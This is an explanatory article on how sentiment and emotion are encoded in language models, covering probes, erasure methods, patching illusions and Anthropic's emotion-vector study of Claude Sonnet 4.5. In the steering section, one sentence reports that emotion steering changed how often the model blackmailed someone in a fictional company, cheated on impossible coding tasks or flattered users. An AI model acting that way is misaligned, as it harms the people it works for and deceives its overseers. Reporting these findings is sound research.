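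For ablation, Khan and colleagues removed the seven-dimensional emotion subspace instead of the sentiment direction. On tweets, this lowered the same model's accuracy from 87.5% to 77.8%, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.5 points. But the emotion ablation changed 8.10% of the vectors' squared length, and the random one changed 0.35%. When they scaled down the emotion ablation to make the changes equally large, it lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points more than the random one. In the half-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.4 points. On SST-2, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant in either after correction for multiple tests.

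The matched test compares removing about a fifth of the emotion component with removing all of a random one, so these small differences don't mean that the emotion subspace is unimportant. The squared length of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so reducing it from 8.10% to the random component's 0.35% means removing only about √(0.35 / 8.10) = 21% of the emotion component.

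Completely removing the emotion subspace lowered SST-2 scores by only 1.5 to 4.2 points, perhaps because the rest of the sentiment direction was enough for the task. Khan and colleagues also changed only the review's tokens, at a layer at least halfway through the model, so the ablation would have missed any sentiment that attention had already moved to later tokens in the prompt, as it does in Pythia.

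## Why decodable information may go unused

The interventions on Pythia show that its answers depend on something along the sentiment direction. Probing alone could not show this, because a model can encode information that it never uses. Even when the model does use the information, a probe's weights may point in a different direction from the one that encodes it.

### Why a probe's weights need not point at sentiment

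Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is sentiment (1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one) and n is noise unrelated to sentiment. The first number is unreliable on its own, since a positive text with n = −3 scores −2. The second contains no information about sentiment. But subtracting the second from the first leaves exactly s, so the best linear probe has weights (1, −1) and classifies every text correctly.

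Changing a text from negative to positive moves its embedding by (2, 0), so only the first number encodes sentiment, even though the probe's two weights are equally large. The probe's weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from (1, 0), the direction along which the model encodes sentiment.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example to warn neuroscientists against treating classifier weights as a map of brain activity. They call the probe's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears a pattern. In another of their examples, a classifier using only the first measurement gets about 93% of cases right. The best classifier using both measurements gets about 99% right by giving twice as much weight to the second, which is useless alone but helps cancel noise in the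 first.

A filter w can be converted into a pattern a by multiplying it by the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings:

a ∝ Σw

If s has variance 1 and n has variance 4, the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 4), so Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), as expected.

This also partly explains why methods of finding a sentiment direction differ. Logistic regression estimates a filter, while the difference of means estimates a pattern. On the film template that Tigges and colleagues used, the two were only 8 degrees apart, so the distinction hardly mattered. It could matter much more for ordinary reviews, which vary in many ways besides sentiment. Researchers should use the filter to measure sentiment but add the pattern to change it, because adding the filter (1, −1) also changes the noise.

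### Two ways to erase a property

Erasure transforms the embeddings so that a given class of probe can no longer recover a property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove each embedding's component along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too.
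4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

In the two-number example, the first round turns (s + n, n) into (n + s/2, n + s/2). The original probe now gives every text a score of zero, but s/2 remains in the first number and has been added to the second. A new probe can use this, so INLP needs another round, which leaves (0, 0) and thus deletes the whole embedding to remove one property.

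*LEACE* (2023) avoids this waste. Its central theorem is that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average embedding. "Better" here refers to the expected loss that a probe minimizes in training, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank positive texts above negative ones more often than chance. For two classes, the LEACE formula comes to

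r(h) = h − (w · (h − μ)) a

where μ is the average of all the embeddings, a is the pattern, and w is the filter, scaled so that w · a = 1. In other words, LEACE measures sentiment with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. In the example, this leaves (n, n).

Mean projection is a simpler alternative that removes the whole component along the difference between the class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection of this kind removed gender information from word vectors about as well as many rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relations between words less. The table compares the methods on the example, again with a noise variance of 4.

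| Method | Result | What becomes of (3, 2) | Average squared change | Sentiment linearly erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 9 | Yes |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | (0, 2) | 5 | Yes |
| LEACE | (n, n) | (2, 2) | 1 | Yes |

The number of directions that INLP removes is therefore a poor estimate of how many dimensions a property occupies. The theorem also limits what we can learn by removing a sentiment direction and training a new probe, because with two classes, removing one dimension is always enough to make the class means equal on the texts used to find it. To learn whether sentiment has further dimensions, researchers need to train the new probe on a different kind of text.

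Linear erasure can also leave behind information that a non-linear classifier can recover. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

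### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each property by removing directions from the last layer's embeddings, then passed the result to BERT's word-prediction step. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

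| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
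| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information does not hurt word prediction. The contrast is clearest with the 12 part-of-speech tags, since erasing them lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than 5. We can conclude almost nothing from the result for dependency labels, because erasing them with INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, which would ruin almost any prediction.

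Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how important that property is for word prediction. They tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can decode a property accurately even when the model does not use it to predict words.

"Unused" here applies only to the last layer and this task. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers, erasing them from layers 5 to 7 had the largest effects. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and retain them in the last layer without using them there.

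With the word hidden, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" instead of "and". We would expect these errors from a model that has lost part-of-speech information, so they are better evidence than the drop in average accuracy.

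*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on single layers of BERT with a set of 18 tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the tags, whereas LEACE erased them by removing 17. Erasing the tags with INLP hurt word prediction most at layer 6, while erasing them with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and hurt it most at layer 11. Which layer's part-of-speech information appears to matter most therefore depends on the erasure method.

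The same paper erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several decoders. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces had no effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from ignoring the context and predicting each token by its frequency. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the damage in Pythia probably comes from later layers receiving vectors unlike any they received in training.

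### Why models encode what they do not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training tasks in which a chosen property could not help a model find the answer. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the three answers. The researchers then probed the trained models for tense on sentences in both past and present tense.

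A probe identified tense 82.8% of the time in a recurrent network trained only on past-tense text, compared with 82.9% in the same network trained on an equal amount of mixed text and 50% by chance. For the number of the subject (singular or plural), the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%.

This information came mainly from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's tense accuracy dropped to about 63%, still well above chance, and again there was almost no difference between the two training sets.

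They also tried an artificial task in which the model had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still tell which strings contained it, though less accurately when the network's vectors were small. Training apparently puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard irrelevant information.

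These were small recurrent networks and models that add up word vectors, but transformers have further reasons to keep unneeded information. Their layers only add to the residual stream, and Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a general-purpose model must handle tasks that aren't known in advance. In their experiments with images, the scores for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected information that could change the answer, although the residual stream contained much more. A model may likewise encode the sentiment of a film review because a later question could require it, even if the next question is who directed the film.

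### Whether the case for use is stronger for sentiment or syntax

If models used the syntax that probes recover, we might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "The critics praise the film" and "The critics praises the film". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

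Structural probe scores explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relation was not statistically significant. They predicted accuracy on only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "herself" with the words they refer to. This is weak evidence, because scores from a control probe with no syntactic target also predicted accuracy on one of the phenomena. The control probe estimated the distance between the context-free vectors of two words with the same part of speech.

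The researchers also checked, for individual sentences in four difficult test sets, whether the probe recovered the specific edge that the choice depended on, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the model and its probe were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time.

These results show that a syntactic probe's score poorly predicts grammatical behaviour, but they don't show that the models make no use of syntax. The models could hardly do well on BLiMP without some information about grammar. They may encode it in a form these probes don't measure, or use only a few of the edges that a probe recovers.

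Editing the syntactic information tests more directly whether the model uses it. For example, "The critic knew the star and the director" can continue with "was late" or "were late". "Was" fits if the critic knew the star and only the director was late, and "were" fits if the critic knew that both were late. If a researcher edits the embeddings towards one reading, the probability of the matching verb should rise. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) ran tests of this kind on BERT-based models in *What if This Modified That?*. According to a summary by Agarwal and colleagues, edits based on a probe could change the output predictably, but the effects were not robust across models or probes.

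The evidence that models use the information a probe decodes is therefore stronger for sentiment than for dependency trees. Patching along the weights of a sentiment probe changed Pythia's answers far more often than patching along a random direction, although the probe wasn't trained to change them. The erasure experiments also give strong evidence that models use parts of speech, but a part of speech describes one word and doesn't specify how the words fit together.

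This lead is partly because sentiment is easier to test. A model can answer "Positive" or "Negative", and a researcher who swaps "great" for "terrible" knows which answer should become more likely. No single next word identifies a parse tree, so researchers have to find sentences in which two parses lead to different next words, and then change many distances between words consistently. The sentiment tests also mostly use prompts that call for an evaluation, so they provide less evidence about whether a model uses sentiment when it continues a news report or a recipe.

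### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can miss a real dependence if the model has another route to the same information. Suppose two attention heads each copy the sentiment of a review to the last token, and the later layers need only one copy. Removing only one head's output doesn't change the prediction, even though the model depends on sentiment.

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT can recover much of what they erased. When they removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, without masking the input words, probes on later layers scored 6 to 13 points below normal. After they erased it in the upper layers, scores fell by 17 to 46 points. The later layers could have rebuilt the tags from neighbouring words or from non-linear traces. *LEACE* therefore erased a property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser after editing the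 layers before it.

Erasing a property can also damage correlated information, which makes a model seem to depend on the property more than it does. In the IMDB dataset, the word "horror" is more common in negative reviews, so the average difference between positive and negative embeddings partly reflects genre. Erasing that difference could make a model worse at predicting "vampire" even if it doesn't use sentiment to predict that word.

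To check for such damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for dependency labels, so erasing the dependency labels must have removed other useful information. This check can miss some damage, because the correct labels raise accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure. A newer eraser, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyzes, removes a property while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and the labels of a chosen task, but it can protect only information that the researcher has specified.

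Patching has a subtler problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A patch can change the output through a path that is inactive on ordinary text. Suppose an embedding has three numbers:

- u equals the sentiment, but later layers ignore it.
- v is zero for every ordinary text, but later layers would respond to it.
- r equals the sentiment, and later layers use it.

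Suppose the logit difference is r + 2v, where v and r are the second and third coordinates of the embedding. A positive text has the embedding (1, 0, 1) and a logit difference of 1, while a negative text has (−1, 0, −1) and a logit difference of −1. Patching the positive text's embedding along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the negative text's component gives (0, −1, 1), which has a logit difference of 1 − 2 = −1.

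The patch has completely reversed the answer without changing r, the only number that normally carries sentiment to the output. Patching u or v alone would do nothing, because later layers don't use u and v is zero in both texts. Patching along the combined direction lets the difference in u push v to a value it never normally has. Makelov and colleagues found such effects in real models, including GPT-2 small on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name.

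In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is mainly about what to call an illusion and how often one occurs. The three-number example is still a good reason not to treat a successful patch as proof that the model normally uses the patched direction.

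For sentiment, the risk is greatest with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its direction from the model's output. Giving weight to v doesn't help an ordinary probe fit its training data, because v never varies there. Tigges and colleagues report that their DAS direction also classified extreme words in web text with 86% accuracy. This doesn't rule out the problem, because the direction (1, 1, 0) includes u and so would also classify texts perfectly. A better check is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and patch the first part alone. If the effect disappears, the original effect probably came from an inactive path.

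### What each combination of results supports

The table assumes that the researcher has compared the probe with lexical baselines, and the intervention with random changes of similar size.

| Probe result | Intervention result | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers sentiment | Output changes as predicted, and unrelated abilities survive | The model probably uses this information for the task tested, provided that the patch did not open an inactive path |
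| Recovers sentiment | Output changes, but unrelated abilities suffer as much | No conclusion about sentiment, since the intervention may have damaged correlated information or the model in general |
| Recovers sentiment | Output does not change | The information may be unused at this layer and for this task, or the model may have a backup; erasing it at every layer would help to decide |
| Does not recover sentiment | Output changes as predicted | The probe may be too simple for the form in which the model encodes sentiment, or the intervention may have opened an inactive path |
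| Does not recover sentiment | Output does not change | No evidence of use here, though the model may encode sentiment at other tokens or layers, or non-linearly |

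## Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which applied probing, geometric analysis and steering to the company's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied emotions rather than sentiment, but the main axis they found separates positive emotions from negative ones. They also used pairs of prompts that differ by a single word or digit, which show how far context changes what a vector encodes.

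### Making a vector for each emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". They had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories. They told it not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so a story about a nervous person had to convey the feeling through details such as sweaty palms or pacing.

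They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens. They left out the first 49 tokens, because the emotion might not be clear by then. The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = mean of h over stories about e − mean of h over the stories for all emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the style of short fiction. Subject matter should mostly cancel out too, because the stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics.

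To measure an emotion at a token, the researchers projected the token's vector onto the emotion's vector. They found that things unrelated to emotion could affect these measurements, so they had the model write unemotional dialogues, some about programming or arithmetic. They computed the principal components of the model's vectors for these dialogues, selected enough of the top components to explain half the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector.

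An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the vector for "afraid" is (3, 4), and neutral texts differ mainly in the second number, which is high for computer code. A token in a harmless program has the vector (1, 10), and a token in a frightening story has (2, 0). Their dot products with the "afraid" vector are 43 and 6, so the program seems more fearful. Removing the neutral component changes the "afraid" vector to (3, 0), and the dot products become 3 for the program and 6 for the story.

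Khan and colleagues had a similar problem in Qwen2.5, where one large neutral component hid most of the overlap between emotion and sentiment. The correction seems to have mattered less in Claude, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without it. When Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2, it removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors.

### A valence axis, and how much of it comes from words

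The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for about a quarter of their variance. Fear and panic are at one end, and joy and optimism are at the other. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, this component's correlation with rated valence was 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues did not use the ratings to find the component, so this is a fairer test than Sun and colleagues' fitted valence-arousal plane. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.68 to 0.89, because there are only 45 emotions.

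Sofroniew and colleagues consider this result a sanity check and expect much simpler models of the same stories to give similar results. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a closely related claim, that the vectors encode emotion concepts and not just emotion words. The original stories were not available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written about 12 emotions under the same ban. Barenholtz represented each story as the average of fixed word vectors. These averages were enough to identify the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common emotion.

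Stories that avoid the word "desperate" can still mention eviction notices and bounced cheques, so the stories alone can't show that Claude's vectors encode more than vocabulary. The more informative part of the Claude study uses prompts whose wording stays nearly constant while the situation changes. Barenholtz points out that word averages cannot explain the results on these prompts.

### One word or one digit changed

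Sofroniew and colleagues compared the readings for "happy" at every token and layer in two versions of a prompt. In both, a user who has been married for ten years says the couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow and asks for advice. The versions differ only in whether the user writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately.

In the early layers, the readings for the two messages differed most at the words "hard" and "good" and hardly at all during the description of the party. In the late layers, the difference persisted through the description, even though its wording was identical in both messages, and was very pronounced just before the reply. Early-layer readings would therefore reflect a cheerful party in both messages, while late-layer readings could show that one of the couples is struggling.

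The results for the second prompt are harder to explain by the emotional associations of words. In this prompt, a user feels great, has no pain left after taking Tylenol, and wants more of it. The dose is either a safe 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At the digit that differs, there was no systematic difference in emotion readings in the early layers. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was largest just before the reply.

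The user expresses no fear in either version, so the "terrified" reading must reflect the danger of the situation or the reply the model is about to give. A sentiment probe trained on reviews would probably label both messages positive.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared users who were feeling an emotion with users who were not. At the emotion word, the readings were similar in the early layers, but by the late layers the reading for the negated emotion had dropped to near zero. Tigges and colleagues had found that negation reversed the sign of a word's sentiment in GPT-2 small. Both results make sense, since "never fail" is praise, but someone who is not happy isn't necessarily sad.

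The layer at which negation shows up also depends on the token. Early layers distinguished the two versions at "now", the last word of the user's statement, but only later layers distinguished them at the colon before the reply. We would expect this pattern if attention had to carry the result from the statement to the colon.

The last of these experiments used 16 texts in which two people have different emotions and a later statement mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the reading for "calm" was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the other person's emotion stayed low. "Her" has no emotional content, so the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text and matched it to the right person. Neither a list of good and bad words nor a running total of the text's sentiment could do this.

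The similarities among the 171 vectors hardly changed across most of these layers, but a direction can still respond to different things at different depths. The "happy" direction responds mostly to nearby words in early layers and to the wider context in later ones.

### The colon before the reply

In the chat format that Sofroniew and colleagues used, the word "Assistant" and a colon come just before the model's reply. The colon is the same in every conversation and, like the commas where Pythia stores sentiment, has no emotional meaning of its own.

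To find out what the model encodes at the colon, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's. In one, the user has cheerfully put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The researchers let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with these averages, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation that ends the user's message.

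So the vector at the colon encodes more about the tone of the reply than the vector at the end of the user's message does. This fits Maheswaran and Desarkar's finding that emotion stays readable at the last token when it helps predict what comes next.

The gap between 0.87 and 0.59 may overstate how well the reading at the colon predicts a particular reply. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight conversations, presumably because the assistant tends to be caring whatever the user writes. If the correlation pools all the emotions and prompts, a tone common to every reply would raise it, even if the readings at the colon carried no information about how the replies differ. Eight prompts are also too few to estimate the gap precisely.

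Whose sentiment a probe measures depends on the token where it is applied. Activations at the end of the user's message mostly reflect the user's situation, while those at the colon after "Assistant" reflect the assistant's reply.

### Steering stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model uses these vectors by asking it to choose between activities. They wrote 64 activities and presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the logits for the two options to calculate an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

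They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took emotion readings on the words describing that activity. Across activities, the "blissful" reading had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's Elo score, and the "hostile" reading had a correlation of −0.74.

For the intervention, the researchers divided the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector at the tokens of only one half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities started with equal scores, the model would choose the steered one 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss.

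Sofroniew and colleagues tested 35 emotion vectors, adding each one at the same strength to several middle layers. Each vector was half as long as a typical residual stream vector, ten times the relative size that Khan and colleagues used in Qwen2.5. The vectors' effects on the preference scores closely matched their original correlations with those scores (r = 0.85). Steering this strong could disrupt the model, but general disruption would not raise the scores for some emotions and lower them for others in line with the earlier correlations.

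Steering with particular emotions also changed how often the model blackmailed someone in a fictional company, cheated on impossible coding tasks, or flattered users. These effects did not depend on valence alone, since "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail rarer.

### A probe for lasting emotion that failed

The emotion vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current words. When the assistant writes a story, for example, the vectors reflect the characters' emotions. People's moods last longer than a sentence, so Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a direction that encodes a speaker's underlying emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker shows it.

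The researchers generated dialogues that begin by describing a character's emotional state. The character expresses the emotion in some dialogues and hides it or talks about something else in others. The researchers trained one logistic regression probe on the speaker's turns from all of these dialogues, holding out 10% of the data. The probe had 15 emotions as classes, so chance accuracy was 6.7%.

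| The character's emotion | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expressed naturally | 71.3% |
| Hidden | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Unexpressed, while writing a story | 76.0% |
| Unexpressed, while discussing other people | 82.6% |

The probe succeeded by the usual standard of probing. It even did better on hidden emotions than on expressed ones, which seems to be what a direction for lasting emotion should do.

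Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents. Even the highest scores were very low, and the passages that received them contained little recognizable emotion. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The opening description may also have helped the probe. If that description was still in the input when they recorded the vectors, attention could have carried the stated emotion to later tokens, where the probe could have detected it even without a lasting emotional state.

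The held-out dialogues could not reveal the problem because they came from the same generator as the training dialogues. Jackson and colleagues' shared templates pose a similar risk. Reading the highest-scoring natural passages is an easy check, and the original emotion vectors had passed it, since their top passages illustrated the right emotions.

Probing with emotion vectors works better for passages than for single tokens. In Hollowell's replication, at least 52% of the emotion vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept. Even when a passage contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

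The failure doesn't show that Claude has no lasting representation of a speaker's emotion. The representation could be non-linear, or the model could reconstruct the emotion when needed. Attention computes a "key" and a "value" vector at each position, which later positions use to find and retrieve information. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that these vectors may preserve the emotion even if no direction in the residual stream stays active throughout the conversation.

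### The same axis at other depths

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, from June 2026, repeated the geometric part of the study in two open models, the 32-layer Apertus-8B and the 42-layer Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets through both models.

The highest correlation between the first component and human valence ratings was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These are close to Claude's 0.81, although *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used a different source of ratings. The correlation appeared at very different layers in the two models. In Apertus, it was near zero for the first half of the network and passed 0.60 only at layer 21. In Gemma, it peaked between layers 13 and 16, and with the stories from Apertus it fell almost to zero by layer 18.

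Gemma may still retain the valence information after a fall to zero, because another distinction could replace valence as the main source of variation without erasing it. The overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors changed only gradually from layer to layer, which supports this reading.

Hollowell found yet another pattern in the 46-layer Gemma 2, where the geometry settled between layers 22 and 26. Hollowell used a base model, so the valence axis doesn't depend on training as an assistant. This agrees with Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison of Claude with its base model, which found that training as an assistant mainly changed how strongly each vector was active. Before replies, "brooding" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful" and "enthusiastic" became less active.

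The replications show that the valence axis is common, but neither included steering, so the evidence that these emotion vectors affect choices still comes only from Claude.

### Emotion, preference, judgement or role-play

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble an emotional person's and depend on representations of emotion concepts. They do not take the results as evidence that models feel emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, contains the same caveat.

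Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that even the functional claim goes beyond the evidence. Williams uses "valence" to mean more than a position on a rating scale. The question is whether the model has states that work like pleasant and unpleasant ones, whether or not they are conscious. The emotion vectors meet some basic conditions for this, since they have positive and negative ends, vary in degree, and respond to the right situations even when the model isn't asked about feelings.

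Other kinds of state would meet those conditions too. A model could have a preference for an activity without any state that works like pleasure. It could judge that an overdose is bad without being upset, as a doctor can. It could also track what a character feels, as an actor does when playing someone in pain. The preference experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because adding "blissful" to an activity's description might only make the model judge the activity to be good.

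Williams lists several tests that could help. Unpleasant states normally motivate people to end them, for instance by taking a painkiller, and bias attention, memory and how people interpret ambiguous situations. Sofroniew and colleagues tested none of this, and they steered with individual emotions but never with the valence component. A person's pain is also their own, whereas Claude's emotion vectors apply equally to the user, the assistant and fictional characters. The study did find separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but who each direction refers to changes when the speaker changes. Williams concludes that the question remains "wide open".

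In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a related objection from psychology. Fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no sign of similar changes in Claude. They also argue that a consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, since brain activity during fear varies widely between people and occasions. This second argument is weaker because each of Claude's vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be stable even if the individual cases vary widely, as Du and colleagues' results for sentiment illustrate.

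In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) later ran some of the tests that Williams wanted, though on open models rather than Claude. The models first wrote about two meaningless "zones" without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the same text through each model again, adding a valence vector only during the passages about one zone. Next, they turned steering off and tested which zone the model would continue in. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to continue in the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. The words were identical in every condition, so the effect must have come from the stored keys and values, where Sofroniew and colleagues had suggested lasting emotional information might be.

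Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a tool that cancelled an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with about 7% under steering in random directions and 4% to 5% under positive steering. Using the tool this way is much closer to taking a painkiller than anything in the Claude study.

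The results gave less support to the idea that the state belongs to the model. In three models, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits. The models seem to have stored the valence as a property of the place, which is closer to a judgement that the place is good than to a memory of having enjoyed it.
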